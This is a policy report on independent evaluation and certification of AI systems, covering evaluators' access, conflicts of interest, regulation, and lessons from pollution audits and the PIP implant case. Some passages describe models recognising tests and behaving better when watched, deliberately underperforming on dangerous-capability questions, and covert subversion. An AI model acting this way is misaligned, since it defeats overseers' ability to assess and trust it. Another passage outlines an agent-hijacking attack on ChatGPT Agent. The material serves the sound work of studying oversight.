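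A certifier would need a pass mark like the one UL 217 sets for smoke alarms, but there is no agreed limit on how much help a model may give someone working with a dangerous virus, or on how often an agent may exceed its instructions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, says it is hard to tell at any given time whether the evaluations are sufficient. Evaluation methods are also unsettled. In August 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still asking for comments on a framework for evaluating AI, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

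There is also no accredited scheme for certifying frontier models. Someone would first have to write the requirements that accreditors would assess evaluators against. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a body to accredit and fund evaluators, arguing that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies choose. This slightly overstates the case, since government institutes also test models, though usually by agreement with the developer.

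A frontier model has no fixed intended use. The same model can write a wedding speech, diagnose a boiler fault and work for hours as an agent with access to a company's computers. Its abilities also depend on the surrounding software that gives it tools and helps it recover from mistakes, which OpenAI calls the "harness". A model that fails a hacking test in one harness may pass in a better one, so even a test of the exact model a customer uses can underestimate what the customer will be able to do with it.

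### What outside evaluators examine

Some evaluators, such as the nonprofit SecureBio, measure capabilities. SecureBio tests whether models have knowledge and skills that could help someone cause a biological disaster. It asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, to learn what a model could do for a person who got past the safeguards. It also keeps some tasks entirely private. If a model does much better on the tasks SecureBio has shared than on the private ones, the shared tasks have probably leaked into its training.

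Some outside evaluators test a developer's safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The team at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, in an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. An assessor who checked only that OpenAI had those other protections would probably have concluded that the flaws were useless to an attacker.

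A third kind of evaluator reviews a developer's arguments and practices. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, does much of this work. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it presented most of its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR (2026) found that a section of another Anthropic report, on the risks of AI doing AI research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and how little such answers reveal about overall risk.

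Anthropic's conclusion may have been right, but the company hadn't shown that it was. A certifier in that position would withhold the certificate until the evidence improved. METR had no certificate to withhold, so it published its criticism. According to its list of updates, METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report.

Governments are also trying to make such work more consistent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government bodies that study AI evaluation, and its ten members include Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance to third-party evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, also supports outside assessment "where appropriate", to confirm a developer's claims and add expertise the developer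 lacks.

### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four business days (six calendar days). Under AEF-1, a disclosure standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often requires at least 20 business days.

Four days may be enough to run an existing set of biology questions, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange answer, build a better harness or write new tasks for an unexpected ability. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said this is because the companies have all the bargaining power.

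Reviews that don't have to fit between a finished model and its launch can last much longer.

| Work | Time | What the evaluators could examine |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | 4 business days | The model before release |
| METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | 3 weeks | The internal monitoring system |
| Transluce, OpenAI's alignment tests | 6 weeks | Selected models, tests and results |
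| METR, pace of AI progress at Anthropic | About 11 weeks of data | Internal data, interviews with staff |
| Apollo Research, covert misbehaviour at OpenAI | 4 months, with a team of 6 | Selected models, training data, records of flagged behaviour, researchers |

Even when outside evaluators get more time and access, the public may not be able to check their results. For its review of Anthropic's pace of AI development, METR studied internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

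Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions require readers to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, much as a buyer trusts a certifier that keeps its report confidential.

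### What AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose

The AI Evaluator Forum's members, who include SecureBio, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Evaluators complete a checklist about their access, resources, conflicts of interest and control over the work. SecureBio's account of how it follows the standard gives a good idea of what a reader should expect to find:

- which version of the model the evaluators tested, for how long, and whether that was enough
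- who paid, and any other conflicts of interest
- whether the evaluators chose the methods and controlled the analysis and the final text
- which tests they ran, with which tools and settings, and the results
- whether any redactions materially affect the conclusions

Without these details, a statement like "outside experts tested the model" could describe anything from an afternoon of questions to months of work. The public learned through AEF-1 that SecureBio had four days for its evaluation. But disclosure doesn't give an evaluator more time, and readers still have to judge how much weight the result deserves.

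METR's disclosures show how close evaluators and developers can be. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them, which it relies on for research and evaluations. In a report that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that this gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also disclosed that it works in a building that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff.

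A complete ban on such ties would leave few people to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1 for requiring too little information about these ties. The checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month, or is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator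 but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so.

He gives a real example of the first problem. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. His source is METR itself, which disclosed the talks to its readers even though that question didn't require it. AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose relevant conflicts, which could cover many of the cases he lists, but it leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant. Adding a question about the previous four years and any job talks would be an easy improvement.

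### When a model recognises the test

Evaluators also have to consider whether a model behaves during a test as it would in real use. Many tests put a model in an invented situation, such as a company where it could delete a record to hide a mistake. A model may behave well because it recognises the test. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their circumstances that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" when they believe nobody is watching.

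A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can fail far less often in testing than in real use. Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. It will then fail only 0.1% of tests. It has a 74% chance of passing 299 tests in a row, compared with 5% for a model that has the same fault but recognises no tests. Running more tests would eventually reveal the fault, unless the model recognised every test.

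Evaluators could correct for this if they knew how often a model recognises tests. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a minimum. The problem can also affect capability tests if a model deliberately does badly on questions about a dangerous skill.

Evaluators can rely less on invented situations by studying models during training and ordinary use. At OpenAI, METR will examine records of what a model did during the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will check whether models attempted subversion while employees used them for ordinary work. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse models during training. These methods depend less on fooling the model, but they require access that only the developer can give.

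Some test results are still useful even when AI systems can tell they are being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about other settings, but he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current AI systems don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company. Anthropic then announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have access similar to an employee's. NPR describes the partnership as the first of its kind. Such evaluators could see problems as they arise instead of receiving a finished model a few days before launch.

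Accenture also works with a different part of Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. A critical safety report could make those tools harder to sell. The two companies didn't address this possible conflict in their press releases. Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) includes a condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they examine. The letter doesn't name Accenture, but Accenture seems to fail this condition unless its other work for Anthropic is minor. An accredited product certifier that helped distribute a customer's product would break a similar rule.

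The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, let them speak to the board, and protect them from retaliation over unflattering findings. Companies could redact findings only for a limited time and for reasons such as security, privacy or intellectual property.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi calls them good choices but argues that the terms fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's project is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce can't publish results about models that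 OpenAI uses only internally.

Some of the terms protect the evaluators. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Goodfire's role is less clearly independent, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025, though he doesn't claim that Anthropic controls it.

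Evaluators also depend on staff being willing to talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

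### Being audited and having models tested

Lawmakers can require a developer to undergo an audit or to have its models tested, and the two requirements would reveal different things. Suppose a developer's safety policy requires biology tests before every release. An auditor can find out whether staff ran the tests and whether managers read the results, without testing the model itself. An evaluator can test the model's knowledge of viruses but may never learn that a manager ignored an earlier warning.

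Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The value of such an audit depends heavily on the standard the auditor uses. If that standard is the developer's own safety policy, the auditor can report that the company broke its promises but not that the promises were too weak. The consequences of an unfavorable audit also matter, because a company that faces only embarrassment may accept that rather than delay a model.

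In California, AB 1405 deals with a registry of auditors and SB 813 with independent verification. A registry can help the public identify auditors, but being listed doesn't show that an auditor can test a frontier model. Verification by independent organisations is closer to certification and raises the same question of who writes the requirements. Fathom has promoted legislation for such organisations.

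In the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company can therefore choose either an auditor, who examines procedures, or an evaluator, who examines models. Because the pledge is voluntary, a bad result carries no legal penalty. The accord may still have had some effect, since OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro.

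The European Union comes closest to requiring developers to have their models tested. NPR reports that the AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them, while Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes independent assessment as a requirement of the EU's code of practice in some cases. Both can be right because signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent evaluators assess models that could pose "systemic" (very large-scale) risks. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

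The second exception matters because the field has only a few dozen organisations. The code also calls for "appropriate" access, which leaves it unclear whether four days is enough. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company must describe the external evaluations in its safety report, so the regulator should at least learn of a bad result.

The EU's AI Office has more power than any outside evaluator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, request access to models and evaluate them itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. A poor test score doesn't automatically lead to a fine, but the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

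The unit responsible has only 36 people, so the Commission also buys outside expertise. SecureBio belongs to a consortium that will help the Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years. The regulator pays for this work instead of the developer, which avoids one of the usual conflicts of interest.

### Levels of assurance

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, wants audits of frontier developers to become as rigorous as those in older industries. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, auditors of AI systems can typically use only what any paying customer can, and rarely see training data or code. AVERI's proposals would give auditors secure access to confidential information to check a company's claims and compare its practices with relevant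 standards.

AVERI proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditors. The levels would help readers see how much the meaning of "independently audited" can vary. AEF-1 is meant to do the same for tests.

A level describes how thoroughly the auditors checked, and so how much confidence their findings deserve, not how safe the company is. A company that passes an AAL-1 audit isn't necessarily safer than one that receives several criticisms at AAL-4, because the AAL-4 auditors had a much better chance of finding problems. If companies start advertising their levels, many customers will probably read them as safety scores.

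### Should certification firms do this work?

Established certification firms already have much of the independence that outside evaluators lack. They separate the people who evaluate from the people who decide, and their accreditors check that they follow rules on impartiality. Large firms such as UL Solutions also have thousands of other customers, so losing a frontier developer's business would do them little harm. An evaluator that depends on early access to models could become unable to do its work if it lost that developer.

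Tech Policy Press's article argues for independent bodies similar to Germany's TÜV organisations. It also proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it examines. Such a fund could support nonprofits just as well, so it isn't in itself a reason to hire certifiers.

The main argument against certification firms is that they have few requirements to certify against. A firm could write its own, as UL Solutions did for UL 3115, but for frontier models the hard part is knowing what to look for. CAISI's team found a serious attack because it kept working on two flaws that looked harmless. A firm that usually checks documents against a list would have trouble doing that, and its mark might reassure people more than a cautious report from METR would. Many certification firms also sell other services to AI developers, so some could fail the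 open letter's condition about other business.

Dividing the work between certification firms and specialists would make more sense. Certification firms are well suited to checking whether a developer followed its own safety policy, kept proper records and acted on warnings. Specialists could test the models and challenge the policy itself. TÜV SÜD and QuantPi divide the work in a similar way in their partnership on robots.

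Established certification firms have so far had little visible role in evaluating frontier models. The embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced are research organisations, a specialist AI company and a consultancy, and none is an established certification firm.

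## Whether a certificate paid for by its holder can be trusted

Certification firms separate the staff who evaluate a product from the staff who decide whether to certify it, but the company that wants the certificate pays for both. Payment becomes a problem when the company can also shop around for a lenient certifier, as companies seeking AI certificates usually can. Learner drivers also pay for their driving tests, but they can't choose a lenient examiner.

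Suppose two certifiers offer to assess the travel insurer's chatbot. One wants 3,000 conversations drawn at random from real use and expects to take four months. The other will accept the insurer's own 500 questions and finish in five weeks. The insurer can compare prices and dates, but its customers see only a logo on a website. If customers trust both logos equally, the stricter assessment costs more and earns the insurer nothing extra. The stricter certifier then loses business and has a reason to lower its standards.

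An assessor can favor a paying customer without anyone lying or taking a bribe. The assessor might accept a weak explanation, or decide that a doubtful result is probably fine, without noticing that the customer's interests influenced the decision.

Only UL Solutions appears to offer certification against UL 3115, so a company that wants that certificate can't look for a laxer certifier. But it can choose a different scheme or go without a certificate, since no law requires one.

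### What pushes the other way

A certifier sells a mark that people trust, so it has a reason to protect that trust. UL Solutions puts its mark on billions of products a year, and a scandal over one chatbot could make buyers doubt the mark on other products. This risk deters a certifier from issuing a doubtful certificate more strongly when the potential loss is larger and the chance of being caught is higher. Suppose a doubtful certificate would bring in £60,000 of profit and has a 1% chance of causing a scandal that costs £2 million. The expected loss is £20,000, so the certificate is still profitable. If the scandal would cost £100 million, the expected loss is £1 million and the firm should refuse.

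Large certifiers therefore have good reason to be careful, but harm from AI may be hard to trace. A recruitment tool can rank women slightly too low for years without anyone connecting this to a certificate. The employees who approve a product may change jobs before the damage appears. UL's AI safety scientists also have a duty to contribute to revenue.

Buyers who rely on a mark repeatedly are another check on certifiers. A retailer that sells thousands of certified products, or an insurer that pays claims on them, can notice that products certified by one firm fail more often and stop accepting its mark. This has worked for electrical goods, but few buyers have seen enough certified AI products to compare certifiers. Accreditation can catch a certifier that breaks its own procedures, but it is less likely to catch one that consistently decides doubtful cases in favor of the companies paying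 it. Liability also gives certifiers a reason to be careful if the people harmed can win in court.

Credit ratings, which bond issuers often pay for, provide some evidence that these checks can fail. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. That is only a correlation, but Duflo and her colleagues also ran an experiment.

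### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure the factories' emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to have technical qualifications and renew their approval every two years, barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

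Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so at least some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, for two years.

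| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central pool |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that affected the auditor | 20% of readings, without notice |
| Pay for accuracy | No | In the second year, fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated the measurements at the same places in the factory, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Checking only one reading in five still deters falsification, because an auditor who falsifies ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked.

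Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some factories under the ordinary system and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low ones. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's audits under the two systems. The difference therefore came from the incentives, not from honest firms joining the reform.

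Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid can affect what they report. It can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of it. Duflo and colleagues did find non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped independently of the other changes. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

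There are good reasons to be cautious about applying the Gujarat findings to AI. Gujarat's auditors competed heavily on price and had much weaker brands to protect than UL Solutions or TÜV SÜD. A second auditor can also remeasure emissions with the same instruments, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether an AI system's explanations are good enough. A chatbot's error rate, however, is easier to check than a factory's emissions, which change from day to day, because a second assessor can run the same version on new questions.

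The law also helped in Gujarat, because a factory that refused an audit risked losing its electricity and water, and the regulator could act on a bad report. But a company that dislikes its assigned assessor can leave a voluntary AI scheme.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with an unapproved industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for the implants and first approved PIP's quality system in 1997. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France court finds TÜV Rheinland negligent in certifying faulty breast implants* (2021), more than 300,000 women received PIP's implants over ten years. The fraud ended only after French health inspectors visited the company in March 2010.

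Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The lower German courts rejected her claim, and Germany's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body had to do under the medical device law of the time. That court's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never ordered an inspection of the implants.

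The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits or to examine devices or a manufacturer's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming compensation to national law.

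In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld a finding that TÜV Rheinland had seen such evidence. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its records but kept the records of its approved gel purchases. These showed that it bought no approved gel in 2004, while making about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. Auditors from the TÜV Rheinland group had checked the purchasing department that year. The court accepted that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking the supplier of the approved gel would also have shown that something was wrong.

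TÜV Rheinland had argued that the comparison was much harder than it looked, because its auditors would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, match it to one type of implant and allow for old stock. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the company says that PIP systematically concealed the evidence, that TÜV Rheinland's role was to verify procedures and not to test finished products, and that the criminal courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud.

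The same 2023 ruling cancelled the order on damages and sent that part of the case to another court. The lower court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the missing purchases should have come to light in November 2004. In January 2026, almost 16 years after the fraud was discovered, a court in Toulon ordered final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each for 371 women, their lawyer told the news agency EFE. He called the decision the first in a series.

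An AI company could do something similar far more easily. Suppose the online appliance shop gets a certificate for an assistant that runs on an expensive language model, and later sends most questions to a cheaper one. The documents still describe the expensive model, and an engineer can switch back to it for an announced audit by changing one setting. An assessor who compared the supplier's invoices with the number of conversations would discover the switch, just as PIP's gel purchases exposed PIP.

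The legal lessons are less readily applied to AI. The rulings concern medical devices, and no court appears to have decided how far they apply to notified bodies under the AI Act. Customers harmed by a product with a voluntary certificate would probably find it harder to sue the certifier, because no law makes that certifier responsible for protecting them. One of the German courts that rejected Schmitt's claim reasoned that the certifier's contract was with the manufacturer and did not include her.

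### Advice and certification at UL Solutions

A certifier that also sells advice has further reasons to be lenient. It may want to keep the advisory work, and if the customer followed its advice, failing the product would mean admitting the advice was bad.

UL Solutions offers AI customers advisory services, training and workshops "to complement" certification, and promises "remediation support" during the evaluation. The advisory services are meant to help customers understand how AI is developed and use it responsibly in their products.

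UL has a stricter rule for some medical device customers. It states on its website that it can't provide consultancy to those for whom it acts as a notified body in the EU or an approved body in Britain, or whom it audits under a programme shared by several countries' regulators. It also says it has processes to identify and manage conflicts of interest and to protect its impartiality. UL's page on AI certification doesn't mention a similar restriction, so the public can't tell whether one company may buy both AI advice and a UL 3115 certificate.

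ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, allows them to charge applicants. It requires a certifier to keep looking for threats to its impartiality and to let people with different interests examine how it handles those threats. A certifier may explain its findings and clarify what a requirement means, but it may not sell consultancy. A separate company in the same group may do so under certain conditions. For example, staff who review products or make certification decisions can't also work for the consultancy, and neither business may suggest that buying advice will make certification easier, faster or cheaper.

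Whether UL's AI services would meet these rules depends on details that UL hasn't published. A workshop on what UL 3115 means by robustness would almost certainly be acceptable. "Remediation support" could mean explaining a fault, which the rules allow, or helping to fix it, which they don't. UL may not be accredited for UL 3115, in which case no accreditor checks whether its support goes beyond explanation. UL could settle much of the question by extending its medical device rule to AI customers.

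UL's publicity also makes it sound closer to its customers than an examiner should be. In a case study on its evaluation of Qcells' energy software, UL says it "helped Qcells demonstrate the safety" of the product. This may only be marketing language, and there is no public evidence that UL treated Qcells leniently.

### Counterfeit marks and the Cyber Trust Mark

Some manufacturers put a certifier's mark on products the certifier never examined. The certifier has a much stronger incentive to stop this than to avoid lax certification, because a counterfeit mark deprives it of a fee as well as damaging its reputation. UL works with customs officers to find counterfeits, uses holographic labels on some kinds of product, and keeps an online directory where buyers can look up certifications.

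Software can't carry a hologram, and anyone can copy a certification mark from a website. Even an honest company can mislead buyers by leaving the mark on its website after the certificate lapses or showing it beside a product the certificate doesn't cover. A buyer should therefore ask the certifier to confirm the product, version and date on the certificate.

UL's own independence has been questioned over its role in a US government program. The Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for smart devices, such as baby monitors, that pass cybersecurity tests. UL Solutions (2024) announced in December 2024 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had chosen it as lead administrator. Six months later, news emerged that the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, had ordered an inquiry into UL and other administrators over possible ties to China. An internal FCC document, first reported by Fox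 News, cited UL's joint venture with a Chinese inspection company and its test sites in China, three of which it called "particularly alarming". According to NTD's *FCC Reviews ‘Internet of Things’ Accrediting Program Over China Security Concerns*, the Epoch Times could not independently verify the document.

UL withdrew as lead administrator of the FCC's cyber label program on 19 December 2025. It said in a letter, quoted in Nextgov's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026), that it had delivered "many of the foundational elements" of the role. It also mentioned unspecified "other considerations". Its work included recommendations on technical requirements, on checks of products already on sale and on the use of the label, according to TechRadar's *Firm overseeing FCC’s Cyber Trust Mark Program withdraws over ties to China*.

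None of these accounts reports that UL passed an unsafe device or that anyone in China influenced its decisions. Large certifiers have laboratories in China because so many manufacturers are there. But the episode shows that a certifier can lose an official role over doubts about its independence from a foreign government, even if nobody questions its independence from its customers. It also shows the risk of depending on one firm. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* reports that the FCC had approved 11 laboratories, but the programme was still not fully running when the agency began looking for a replacement for UL.

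### Remedies and what they cost

Assigning assessors would stop companies from choosing lenient ones. But a company might get an assessor who knows little about its kind of product, and certifiers would have less reason to work quickly or keep prices down. Annex VII of the AI Act lets providers that need a notified body apply to one "of their choice", except in the few cases where a public authority does the assessment or the European Commission takes charge of it. None of the main voluntary AI schemes appears to assign assessors at random.

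If fees went into a common pool, a certifier's income would no longer depend on pleasing a particular customer. Somebody would have to decide what a fair assessment costs and collect the fees from every applicant. In Gujarat the reformed fee was almost twice what factories usually paid, and the researchers raised the money, so the experiment doesn't show that an industry would fund such a pool itself. Voluntary AI certification has no such pool. The European Commission pays outside experts, including SecureBio, to help it monitor general-purpose models, but they don't issue certificates.

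For AI, unannounced checks may give the most assurance for the effort. An assessor could open an ordinary account, ask a certified chatbot 300 new questions and read the answers in about ten hours, at two minutes each. The company couldn't switch models first. The questions would have to resemble those of real customers, and the assessor would have to avoid causing real refunds or bookings. UL's contract allows visits without notice, but UL hasn't said how often it makes them. The AI Act's surveillance rules for notified bodies, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 7*, don't mention unannounced visits.

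Publishing assessment reports would let outsiders compare certifiers. A buyer could see, for example, that one had run 3,000 tests and another 50. Companies would object that the reports reveal trade secrets or help attackers, and some might stop applying. A summary listing the version tested, the number of tests, the failures and the exclusions would avoid most of these problems. UL gives its report to the customer and doesn't normally publish it. Outside evaluators of frontier models are more open, and some follow a disclosure standard, AEF-1.

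If companies had to report a certified system's serious failures to a public register that named the certifier, lax certifiers would eventually stand out. But companies would have to investigate complaints they might prefer to ignore, and the most careful companies would look worst at first because they would find the most failures. UL can already ask for its AI customers' complaint records, but it doesn't promise to publish anything from them. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities.

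Liability makes certifiers bear some of the cost of their mistakes. It also raises insurance premiums, which certifiers pass on in their fees, and could lead them to refuse new kinds of product. Notified bodies and ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers already need insurance or an equivalent, though for ISO/IEC 42001 it doesn't have to cover harm from faulty products. As the PIP case shows, compensation can take so long that it does little to change a certifier's current behavior.

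The Gujarat experiment combined several of these measures, and they probably work best together. A company can still pressure an assigned assessor if nobody checks the assessor's work, and unannounced checks achieve little if customers can switch to a certifier that doesn't make them.

### Whether certified AI products cause less harm

Nobody appears to have published evidence that certified AI products cause less harm than similar uncertified products. UL Solutions says its service supports "safer system behavior" and more predictable outcomes, but its page has no figures on accidents, complaints or failures before and after certification.

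Such evidence is hard to find because the schemes are so new and small. Suppose one AI product in a hundred causes a serious incident each year. Even if certification did nothing, 50 certified products would have about a 60% chance of a year without a serious incident, so a clean record at this stage would be very weak evidence that certification works.

Even with larger numbers, a simple comparison of certified and uncertified products could mislead. Careful companies are probably more likely to apply for certificates, and their products might cause less harm even if the assessment changed nothing. Researchers could avoid this problem by choosing at random which applicants to assess first, then comparing the error rates of the assessed products with those of products still waiting. They would have to measure the errors themselves, as the researchers in Gujarat measured pollution at the factories,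 instead of relying on the certifiers' reports.
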